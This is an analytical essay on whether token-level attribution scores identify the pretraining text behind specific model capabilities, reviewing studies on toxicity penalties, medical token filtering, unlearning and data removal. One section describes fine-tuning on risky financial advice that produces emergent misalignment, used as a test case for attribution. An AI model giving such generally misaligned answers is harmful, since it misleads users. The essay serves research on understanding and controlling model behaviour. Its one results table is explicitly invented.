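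The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A document with a single enormous score might have a rescaled count of 0.01 and a rescaled sum of 0.5, which gives a harmonic mean of about 0.02. A document with 0.3 on both gets 0.3, so it ranks far higher. Documents in which one odd token has nearly all the influence therefore rank lower. Grosse and colleagues similarly left such passages out of their lists.

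The top 1 percent of a billion tokens is 10 million, so at least half of the 20 million selected tokens are neighbours that did not have a top score.

Finally, Coalson and colleagues changed the training loss so that the model loses by predicting the selected tokens:

loss = −Σ log *p* (other tokens) + λ Σ log *p* (selected tokens).

With λ = 1, a selected token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, the token contributes −4.6, so training lowers the probability to reduce the loss. With λ = 0, which is loss masking, the selected tokens are left out of the loss but stay in the text as context.

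The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The second column is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The last column is accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a story passage.

| Training | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 20.80 | 47.6% |
| Clean text in place of sequences that a classifier flags | 33.4% | 20.60 | 46.4% |
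| Selected tokens masked (λ = 0) | 26.3% | 20.78 | 48.2% |
| Selected tokens penalised (λ = 1) | 8.5% | 21.88 | 46.2% |
| Tokens with top ordinary influence scores penalised | 43.4% | 21.04 | 48.1% |
| Sequences that a classifier flags penalised | 21.1% | 88.43 | 16.9% |

Masking is the most informative of these interventions because it removes only what the model would have learned from predicting the selected tokens. It cut toxicity by more than half and left perplexity and final-word accuracy about the same. If the selected tokens had mainly taught general English, masking them should have had little specific effect on toxicity. Masking also worked better than replacing whole sequences flagged by the same classifier that later judged the outputs, although some of that gain may come from selecting individual tokens rather than whole sequences.

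This is fairly good evidence that token scores with a control subtracted can find text with a specific effect. However, Coalson and colleagues do not report masking a random 2 percent of tokens, though that seems unlikely to halve toxicity. Each result comes from a single training run. The two general measures use only harmless text, so they would not detect damage to abilities closely related to toxicity, such as writing an angry character or understanding an insult.

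In a preliminary check of a related ability, Coalson and colleagues further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the penalty and then fine-tuned it on chat data. It recognised 76.7 percent of toxic sentences, compared with 87.5 percent for the same model without the penalty. Both models also called most harmless sentences toxic, so the comparison is crude.

Toxicity is probably an easy case as well. A model is explicitly toxic when it produces certain words, so the tokens to mask are often the behaviour itself. Medical knowledge is different. In the metformin sentence, the token that requires the fact is "type", and masking "type" everywhere would remove little medical knowledge.

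The penalty had a much larger effect than masking, but it reduced fluency, especially in larger models. Perplexity rose by 4 percent in the 160-million-parameter model, 5 percent in the 410-million-parameter one, 19 percent in the billion-parameter Pythia and 29 percent in a Llama model of about the same size. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increases to the small corpus and expect them to shrink with more data. Applying the penalty to already trained models raised perplexity by at most 6.5 percent. A penalty above 1 made training unstable, and the models began repeating tokens endlessly.

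The large effect of the penalty does not mean that the selected tokens were the source of nearly all the toxicity, because a penalty teaches the model to avoid certain text rather than just keeping it from learning to produce that text. The penalty worked on Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters that had already trained on a different corpus, so the penalised text could not have been the only source of their toxicity. Coalson and colleagues also looked for a direction separating toxic prompts from harmless ones in the activations of the billion-parameter Pythia model. Pushing the penalised model backwards along this direction made it produce toxic text for every prompt, which suggests that it had learned to suppress toxicity rather than never having learned it.

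The selection procedure makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the token scores. When the experimenters penalised only the top-scoring tokens, without neighbours, 43 percent of prompts still led to toxic text. Adding one neighbour on each side cut this to 9 percent, but adding two raised it to 45 percent. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window takes in too much harmless text. That may be right, but the swings are very large for such a small change, and with only one run per setting, they could be due to chance.

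Ordinary influence scores, without the subtraction or the selection procedure, also gave 43 percent. Leaving out the neighbours was therefore about as bad as leaving out everything, so the experiment can't show that the subtraction helped on its own. Penalising the tokens with the highest ordinary scores raised perplexity by only 1 percent, which is a little surprising if those tokens were mostly "the" and commas. Fewer of them may have been function words than the explanation assumes, or the model may have learned the same grammar from the many copies that remained.

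Coalson and colleagues provide more direct evidence of redundancy. They selected tokens with four different models, and any two selections shared 45 percent of their tokens on average, far more than the 2 percent expected by chance but still less than half. Even so, using one model's selection to train another changed the share of toxic prompts by at most 4.5 percentage points. Many different sets of tokens seem to work, so a token's presence in one set is little evidence that the token was needed.

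### Unlearning one part of the corpus

Retraining is expensive for large models, so some researchers use unlearning instead. They adjust the finished model until it predicts certain text badly, then test which abilities get worse. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to check attribution scores for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

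They scored 5.7 million pretraining documents with TrackStar. They consider a single document's score too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each of 576 groups. Each group combines one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as social life with question-and-answer forums. They scored the groups for four multiple-choice benchmarks, which test reasoning about everyday social situations (SocialIQA), science reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and knowledge of science and mathematics. The high-scoring groups differed clearly between the two reasoning benchmarks and less between the two knowledge benchmarks. Literature scored high for SocialIQA, presumably because fiction often describes what people want and feel.

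Matlin and colleagues then had the pretrained model unlearn high-scoring text and compared the damage with that from unlearning random text on the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring text did more harm to the benchmark that text was supposed to support, and the damage was selective rather than general. Random text from the whole corpus would have been a weaker control. Unlearning novels would probably hurt social reasoning more than unlearning car manuals, but a simple topic classifier could have predicted that. Holding the topic fixed tests whether the scores add information beyond topic. The experiment still unlearned large bodies of documents, so it doesn't show which tokens in a novel matter. Matlin and colleagues describe the validation as partial.

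Unlearning a text also tests something different from removing it and retraining. Suppose a model learned what embarrassment is from both novels and forum posts. Retraining it without the novels might change nothing, because the forum posts contain the same information. Making the trained model unlearn the novels could damage its grasp of embarrassment, whichever text that came from. This makes unlearning useful when text is redundant, but the damage shows only that the model relies on similar features for the text and the benchmark, not that it learned the ability from that text.

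### When removal does no better than chance

In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee (2026) report that, contrary to their expectations, they mostly failed to remove unwanted behaviour from a chat model by finding the fine-tuning examples responsible for it. They started from a version of OLMo 3 that had finished pretraining and mid-training, an intermediate stage that here used 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code, instruction following and worked reasoning. To save compute, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, or 1 percent of the developers' fine-tuning set, and trained only a small set of added weights.

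They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they scored all the examples with four methods. The first was EK-FAC. The second was a probe, which rates an example by the model's activations on it. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on each example with how it had shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was a judge, a separate language model that read and rated each example. They removed the top 10 percent of examples, and in a second round the top 25 percent, then fine-tuned again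 and asked 100 test questions per behaviour. As a control, they fine-tuned a model after removing the same number of examples at random.

For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. The most striking case is the phrase about valid feelings. Only about 50 examples, fewer than 0.2 percent, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour did not reduce the model's use of the phrase.

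After retraining without the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, the model mentioned ethical frameworks less. But it also behaved like the model before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours, so the fine-tuning had gone badly. If Rosser and Lee had measured only ethical frameworks, this would have looked like the best result in the study.

Removing high-scoring examples did weaken refusal, most of all when the probe or the judge chose them. Rosser and Lee also tested adding examples. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more often. When they added the top 25 percent of examples that the judge or the probe had chosen for refusal, the model began to refuse. Refusal was the only behaviour that both weakened when the chosen examples were removed and appeared when they were added.

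To check that their methods could find a responsible source at all, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The bad advice causes emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that Kowal and colleagues also studied. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest:

| Examples removed | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
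| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Every bad example | 6,000 | 0% |

Random removal leaves the proportion of bad examples at about half but reduces their number, which may be why misalignment still fell. EK-FAC lowered misalignment by only 1.8 points more than random removal, which is about the difference chance alone would produce with 800 answers per model.

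EK-FAC also did worse than the activation method, although it removed 191 more bad examples. Either it tended to remove the less harmful ones, or the two fine-tuning runs differed by chance. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore not a reliable measure of how much removing the data it selects will change the model.

### What a null result can mean

If removing high-scoring text does no better than removing random text, the scores may be wrong. The financial-advice test supports this explanation for EK-FAC. The source of the behaviour was known, and removing all of it eliminated the behaviour, yet EK-FAC barely beat chance. We therefore can't infer much about where the seven behaviours come from based on EK-FAC's failure on them. The judge found 97 percent of the bad examples, so its failures are more informative.

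The judge may have had an easier task in that test, however, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. For the broader behaviours, Rosser and Lee used the same instructions with a different description of the behaviour. The instructions told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and going along with false premises. Those instructions suit a behaviour like presenting both sides better than they suit the use of bold type or one particular phrase.

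Rosser and Lee ran a test that doesn't depend on attribution scores. They deleted every double asterisk, which marks bold text, from the fine-tuning data and retrained the model. The new model used bold in as many answers as before, so it must have learned to write bold text at an earlier stage of training. Since removing every double asterisk didn't stop this, removing only those in the highest-ranked fine-tuning examples wouldn't have either, however accurate the ranking.

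Rosser and Lee think most of the other behaviours have a similar history. In their view, the model learned them in mid-training as parts of an assistant persona, and fine-tuning only makes it adopt that persona more consistently. If they are right, almost any assistant-like data would bring out all of these behaviours. The mid-training data did include an instruction set that the developers later used to build part of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, even though coding problems presumably contain little politics.

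Rosser and Lee also consider another possible explanation for the coding result, which is that fine-tuning might really teach these behaviours, with every example contributing a little. Removing the top-scoring examples would then have about the same effect as removing random ones, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Suppose 60 percent of answers show a behaviour and the top 10 percent of examples account for 15 percent of it. If the effects simply add up, removing these examples lowers the rate to 51 percent, while removing a random 10 percent lowers it to 54 percent. With 100 answers per model, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 3-point gap would go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues had a much better chance of seeing an effect, since the top 10 percent of their sequences had up to half of the total influence.

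A simple test that involved no training supports the persona explanation. Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," as an assistant often would. This moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model in most respects, and closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but it did not make the model refuse more often. A model can't learn anything about politics or ethics from one word, so it must already have been able to act this way. The gap also shrank when they compared only answers that would be usable from an assistant. The mid-trained model gave such answers 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after their fine-tuning, so some of the original gap came from how well the models stayed on task.

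But the persona explanation doesn't fit another experiment well. If the model had learned these behaviours in mid-training, removal should work much better on a model that skipped this stage. Such a model almost never gave a usable answer at first, and starting with "Okay," didn't help. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it for four times as long, until it acted like an assistant and showed mostly the same behaviours. They then repeated the removals for two behaviours, and targeted removal worked only somewhat better than it had on the mid-trained model. Perhaps the model had picked up the behaviours from conversations in ordinary web text, or perhaps many fine-tuning examples do each contribute a little. Both explanations may be partly right.

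Redundancy is different because the effect comes from a limited set of texts, any of which would be enough. Suppose 1,000 pages in a pretraining corpus state what metformin treats, and an experimenter removes the 100 with the highest scores. The retrained model still learns the fact from the other 900. Removing 100 random pages from a corpus of millions also changes nothing, because it probably removes none of the relevant ones. The two removals give the same result, even though the scores correctly identified pages that could have taught the fact.

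This is probably usual for common facts in pretraining, and the problem is worse for tokens than for documents. Masking one occurrence of "type" leaves every other statement of the fact in place, often in the same document. A null result for a small set of tokens is therefore very weak evidence unless the experimenter also removes the other text from which the model could learn the same thing.

Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the phrase about valid feelings. Only about 50 examples contained the phrase and about 300 contained the word "feeling", so a good method could have included them all in the 2,500 it removed. The persona explanation doesn't fit well either. Rosser and Lee cut off an answer just before the phrase, had each model continue it, and concluded that fine-tuning had taught this behaviour, as it had taught refusal. Yet removal worked for refusal and not for the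 phrase. The methods may have missed the relevant examples, or the model may have learned a sympathetic manner from many conversations that never use the phrase and already known from earlier training which words go with that manner.

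## What experiment would show that high-scoring tokens carry one capability?

If thousands of pages teach the same fact, an experimenter has to remove nearly all of them to see an effect. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine by filtering individual tokens out of pretraining text, and they checked whether the model got worse at other subjects. They chose the tokens with a classifier instead of attribution scores, so their results don't establish what a high score means, but they are an example of an effect specific to one capability.

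### Filtering medical tokens with a classifier

To find medical tokens for training the classifier, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder built for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations down into features. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the features that concern medicine. After a check on the descriptions, 600 features remained. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average). They also labelled any neighbouring token on which a medical feature was active, and repeated this step outwards until no more neighbours qualified.

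Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" means different things in a virology paper and a computing manual. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11 percent of tokens.

They then pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models they used loss masking, and for others token replacement, which also swaps the medical tokens for a placeholder. They trained a third set without the documents that a similar classifier marked as medical.

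With token replacement, the largest model did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did as badly as one trained with about one-thirtieth. Compute-optimal training takes compute roughly proportional to the square of model size, so an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute would have about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line, but this can't explain such a large gap between 7,000 and 30.

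The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Scores on other exams hardly changed, except for a slight decline in biology. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 percent. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did, probably because medical tokens are scattered. About 77 percent of documents contain at least one, and half the tokens in the documents classed as medical aren't medical.

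Biology may suffer more than the exam scores suggest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained their own token-filtered models as a comparison for another method. They measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions and found these increases over an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Documents removed: medicine | Documents removed: biology | Tokens replaced: medicine | Tokens replaced: biology |
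|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token replacement raised the medical loss roughly twice as much as document filtering did, but under both methods the biology loss rose by about a quarter to a third as much as the medical loss. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at equal medical loss, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but the damage to biology looks small or large depending on the measure. Loss on general web text rose by at most 0.06, so the damage was far from general.

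### What wrong labels do

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. Suppose 20 percent of tokens are medical and an experimenter flips a tenth of all labels. The filter then misses a tenth of the medical tokens and wrongly catches non-medical tokens that make up 8 percent of the corpus. The missed tokens probably matter more, because a model can learn a fact after seeing it stated only a few times.

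Lowering the classifier's threshold makes up for some of these errors. The filter then catches nearly all the medical text and a lot of other text, and a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. But more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Attribution scores are also noisy, so a ranking that finds most of the right tokens might have little effect on the retrained model because of the ones it misses.

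The classifier experiment shows that a model's medical ability depends on tokens we can identify, and that filtering them from pretraining mostly affects that ability. It doesn't show that every filtered token mattered, and it couldn't test tokens that improve medical performance without looking medical.

### The missing test

An attribution version of the experiment would have four steps:

1. Pretrain a reference model on the full corpus and save checkpoints along the way.
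2. Score every training token against half the questions in a medical benchmark.
3. Mask the loss on the top 10 percent of tokens and pretrain new models from scratch.
4. Measure the loss on the other half of the medical questions and on several control domains, such as biology, ordinary prose and a law exam with the same layout.

Each token's score should come from the gradient of the loss at that token, because masking removes exactly that loss. Splitting the benchmark matters because removal tests often measure success on the same items that produced the ranking. For example, in its GPT-2 experiment, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) ranks blocks of training text by their influence on 50 validation blocks, removes up to 300 of the training blocks, and measures perplexity on the same 50 validation blocks. This is a fair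 test of whether the scores predict the loss on those validation blocks, but a weaker test of whether the removed text matters for the subject as a whole.

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published run of this test. In the closest experiment, Coalson and colleagues masked tokens chosen by attribution and retrained the model, but they studied toxic language and did not include a control that masked matched random tokens.

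### Which tokens to compare

Masking random tokens would show how much the medical loss rises simply because the model has less to learn from. *Surprise Masking* (2026) makes this comparison in trying to keep private data out of models. It masks tokens according to the probability a model assigns them, and its masks cover more of the private tokens and fewer of the others than random masking does at the same budget.

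For attribution, purely random tokens are too easy a comparison. High-scoring tokens probably differ from ordinary ones in ways that have nothing to do with medicine, so each should have a random counterpart that resembles it in four respects:

- **Loss.** A token that the model predicts badly has a large gradient, so masking it removes more learning of every kind.
- **Frequency.** Masking rare words mostly affects names and technical terms, while masking common words affects grammar.
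- **Position.** Near the start of a document the model has little context, so it learns mainly which words are common.
- **Topic.** Almost any token on a medical page may teach some medicine.

If the masked set includes "type" in our metformin sentence, its counterpart would be a word from another medical page that is equally common, about as hard to predict, and at about the same place on the page. If masking the high-scoring tokens does more harm than masking their counterparts, word frequency, predictability, position, or subject can't easily explain the difference.

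Matching on topic can hide a real effect, though. If the scores work only by picking out medical pages, the loss in medical ability will be just as large for the counterparts, and the scores will seem useless. Adding a second random set, matched on everything except topic, would reveal the effect.

Another model should train without the tokens that score highest on the law exam. This tests whether medical scores select anything that scores for an unrelated exam would miss. If removing either set of tokens raises the medical loss by the same amount, the medical scores pick out text that helps with exams or English in general. It would also be sensible to test the medical scores after subtracting the law scores, but the plain scores have to be tested first because most people would use those.

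Finally, another model should be trained with the same number of tokens masked, but with a medical classifier choosing them. Without this comparison, if masking the high-scoring tokens affected other subjects as well as medicine, the reason could be that no filter can separate medicine from other subjects in a model that small. If masking the classifier's tokens has an effect specific to medicine, then the experiment could detect such an effect.

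### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the increase in loss compared with a model trained on every token. The law exam is the control domain.

| Tokens masked (invented data) | Medical loss | Control loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution scores | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Matched random | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Chosen by a classifier | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

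In this invented case, masking the high-scoring tokens raises the medical loss five times as much as masking the matched random ones, so the high-scoring tokens cause some of the model's medical performance. But masking them raises the law loss nearly as much. After subtracting the increases for random tokens, the loss rises by 0.24 for medicine and 0.19 for law, so about four fifths of the effect is general. Masking the classifier's tokens has a large effect on medicine and almost none on law.

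The remaining 0.05 may only mean that one exam's loss rises more easily than the other's. Masking the tokens scored against the law exam would test this. If that raised the law loss by 0.30 and the medical loss by 0.25, masking each set would raise the loss on its own exam slightly more than on the other. A medical loss that rises more easily couldn't explain that, since it would rise more in both cases.

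Equal increases in loss don't necessarily mean equal harm, either. Suppose that doubling the training compute lowers the medical loss by 0.05 and the law loss by 0.10. An increase of 0.30 in the medical loss then undoes six doublings, a 64-fold slowdown, while an increase of 0.25 in the law loss undoes only two and a half, a slowdown of about sixfold. The tokens look much more specific to medicine on this measure than they do from the raw losses. Converting losses into compute, as Rathi and Radford do, puts the two subjects on the same scale, but it would be best to report the raw losses too.

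Masking the classifier's tokens also raises the medical loss more than masking the high-scoring ones, 0.40 against 0.30. Such a result would mean that the scores are wrong or that the effects of single tokens don't simply add up, because otherwise the top-scoring tokens would be the most harmful set of that size to mask. Redundancy could be the reason. If many statements repeat the same fact, each may deserve only a tiny score, but masking the classifier's tokens removes them all together.

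### Redundancy and group effects

Results from Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that it is hard to remove a fact by filtering the training data. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found which facts it had learned. They then trained another without the sentences that mention both entities in any of those facts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one entity, unless that entity was very common. On facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. By these figures, the full model answered correctly on about 660 facts, and the filtered model still did so on some 400 of those. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have guessed the answers from related text.

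So masking the top 10 percent of tokens could leave most medical facts intact even if the scores are good. The effect also depends on how the mask is spread. *Surprise Masking* points out that two masks covering the same share of private tokens can leave different risks, because one may leave every occurrence of some private value exposed. In medicine, masking every statement of 90 percent of the facts would remove much more knowledge than masking 90 percent of the statements of every fact, which may remove little. An experimenter should therefore count how many statements of each benchmark fact the mask leaves.

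This count is difficult for real facts because a page can imply what metformin treats without saying so. Invented facts are easier to count. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses a benchmark of fictitious facts, so only the documents that state a fact can be its source. It also changes one property of the corpus at a time. A pilot for the token test could add several hundred invented drugs to the corpus, some described once and others a hundred times. We would then know how redundant the information about each drug is.

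Ranking all the tokens once also doesn't account for how their effects depend on one another. One remedy is to mask the top 2 percent, train a new model, score the remaining tokens with it, and repeat. Once most statements of a fact are gone, those that remain should matter more and move up the ranking. Five rounds would mask about 10 percent of the corpus, but each round requires a new training run.

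### Noise, checkpoints and answer format

Two training runs on the same text give slightly different models. Suppose the medical loss minus the control loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. With three runs per set of masked tokens, the difference between two sets has a standard error of about 0.033, so an effect of 0.05 could easily be chance. With ten runs per set, the standard error is about 0.018, and the same effect would be fairly convincing.

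Results on single questions are noisier than averages. The filtered Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but by their figures it also gained about 160 that the full model missed. They suggest that removing Warsaw from the text makes the model less likely to give it as the answer to questions about other capitals. That may explain some of the gains, but chance could explain others, because each model was trained only once and the data order differed between them.

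The new runs should also start from different random weights than the reference model did. Otherwise the experiment might show only that the scores predict what happens in one run. For the random comparison, the experimenter should draw new tokens for each run, in case one draw is unusual.

The choice of checkpoint could change which tokens score highest. Early in pretraining the model is still learning grammar, so general text should score well. By the end, the gradients of common medical facts have shrunk. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes a separate score for each checkpoint and each validation domain, and uses three runs per model size with different starting weights and data orders. The token test could do the same, and mask the tokens selected at early and late checkpoints in separate models. Masking has to begin at the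 start of training, whichever checkpoint supplies the scores. Rathi and Radford found that starting 40 percent of the way through training made their filter about ten times less effective.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* reports that gradients depend heavily on answer format, so the final test should include medical questions in a format that the scoring questions didn't use. If the medical loss rises only in the original format, the masked tokens probably taught the model how to answer that kind of exam.

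### What a model learns from masked tokens

Tokens whose loss is masked still serve as context for predicting later tokens. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10 percent of the tokens in a model's pretraining text with plausible wrong words, which made the model worse on clean text. Masking the loss at exactly those positions recovered none of the damage in either of the two models they tried, and one ended up slightly worse. When they instead kept the loss and added an input signal marking the wrong words as unreliable, they recovered about 40 percent of the damage. Much of the harm evidently came from using the wrong words as context for predicting the correct ones that followed.

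Yuan and colleagues studied errors rather than knowledge, but a model could learn medical facts in the same way. Suppose an experimenter masks "type 2 diabetes" in our sentence, and the page later says that patients should have their kidneys checked. To predict "kidneys", the model can use both "metformin" and "diabetes", and it may learn that the two belong together. Masking could therefore understate how much the masked tokens matter.

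Measuring loss could also overstate how much masking reduces the capability. A model that was never trained to predict "diabetes" will give the word a low probability even where it has learned the fact from context. Rathi and Radford note that masking acts directly on the losses they measure, which is why they also used multiple-choice exams and free answers. A multiple-choice answer is just a letter, so the model can answer correctly without producing a medical word.

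The test should also include token replacement, because it removes the high-scoring tokens from the context the model learns from. If many of those tokens are function words, however, replacing them would leave gaps in nearly every sentence, which alone might lower performance on every subject. The matched random tokens therefore need to be replaced in a separate copy of the text, so that we compare two copies with the same number of gaps.

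### Dose, restoration and relearning

Masking different shares of the tokens, say 1, 3, 10 and 30 percent, would show whether the result depends on the cutoff. Coalson and colleagues varied the share they penalised only from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, which may be enough for toxic words but is probably too little for medicine. If a hundred sentences state a fact and, as in the simple model of Guu and colleagues, training on each one halves a loss that starts at 100, then masking 90 of them leaves a loss of about 0.1, masking 97 leaves 12.5, and masking all of them leaves 100. The medical loss could therefore stay flat over most of the range and then rise steeply. An experimenter who masked only one small share would wrongly conclude that the tokens don't matter.

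To help separate the general tokens from the medical ones, the experimenter could start from the full mask, unmask the tokens that also score high on the law exam, and train again. If the law loss returns to normal while the medical loss stays high, the high-scoring tokens included both kinds, and the experimenter can use the law scores to tell them apart. If both losses return to normal, nearly all the high-scoring tokens were general.

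The experimenter could also start from the classifier-filtered corpus and restore only the high-scoring tokens. If medical performance recovers faster than it does after restoring the same number of other medical tokens, the scores have identified which medical text matters most. Restoring tokens tests whether they are enough to produce the capability, while masking them tests whether the model needs them.

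A third check is how quickly the models relearn medicine. The experimenter trains each finished model further on medical text and counts the tokens it needs to match the unmasked model. Rathi and Radford compared their largest models with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on medical text. Models trained with document filtering, loss masking and token replacement needed about 1.5, 3 and 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Replacement took about four times as much relearning as masking, as we would expect if models learn some medicine from masked tokens that they still see as context.

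Neither a high loss nor slow relearning shows on its own that a model lacks the knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, RMU raised the medical loss by 4.69 and token replacement by only 3.04, yet the RMU model caught up after 150,000 tokens of medical papers, while the token-replacement model needed 230,000. Their own method trains the model to predict medical text badly at regular intervals during pretraining, and that model needed 2.09 million tokens. None of the models in the proposed test would be trained to predict any text badly, so differences between them should mostly reflect what they had failed to learn.

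Further training on different kinds of text could show whether removing the high-scoring tokens caused general or medical damage. Suppose we train a model without those tokens, then train it further on legal text alone. If its medical loss returns to normal, the model probably lacked English or exam technique. If only medical text helps, it probably lacked medical knowledge.

### From small models to large ones

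The experiment needs 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five sets of models (unmasked, high-scoring, matched random, law-scored and classifier-chosen), and more if doses or rounds are added. This seems feasible at 521 million parameters, since Rathi and Radford trained models of that size on two graphics processors. It is not feasible for the largest commercial models, so the value of the test depends partly on whether results from small models also hold for large ones.

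Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different bodies of text, such as Wikipedia alone or web pages selected for a particular task. They then checked whether the text that gave small models a low loss on a test also gave a low loss to a model with 760 million parameters. For models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train, the losses generally correlated strongly, even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exam scores to be informative, but this result suggests that the loss on the right answers may still be informative.

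The correlation was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two of the six tests: SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, which asks for general knowledge and is probably the closest of the six to a medical exam. Results for single questions in SQuAD also carried over less reliably than averages did. Wikipedia differs from a web crawl far more than one 10 percent mask differs from another, so small models may predict large differences between training texts but not small ones.

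Whether attribution scores carry over from one model to another is a separate question. Khaddaj and colleagues found that, on one standard set of photographs, scores from image classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest classifier's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, though neither predicted it well (the correlations were 0.19 and 0.21). The evidence for language models is mixed. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores of two models of different sizes, but Coalson and colleagues used tokens selected using one model to make another less toxic.

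The test should therefore use at least three model sizes. At the largest size, one set of models should train without the tokens that the largest model scored highest, and another without the tokens that the smallest model scored highest. If removing the small model's tokens works about as well, developers could score a corpus with less compute. The test should also track the trend across sizes, because the medical slowdown from classifier-based filtering grew with model size. If the gap between medical and control loss also grows with size when the high-scoring tokens are removed, small models will make attribution look less specific than it would be in large ones.
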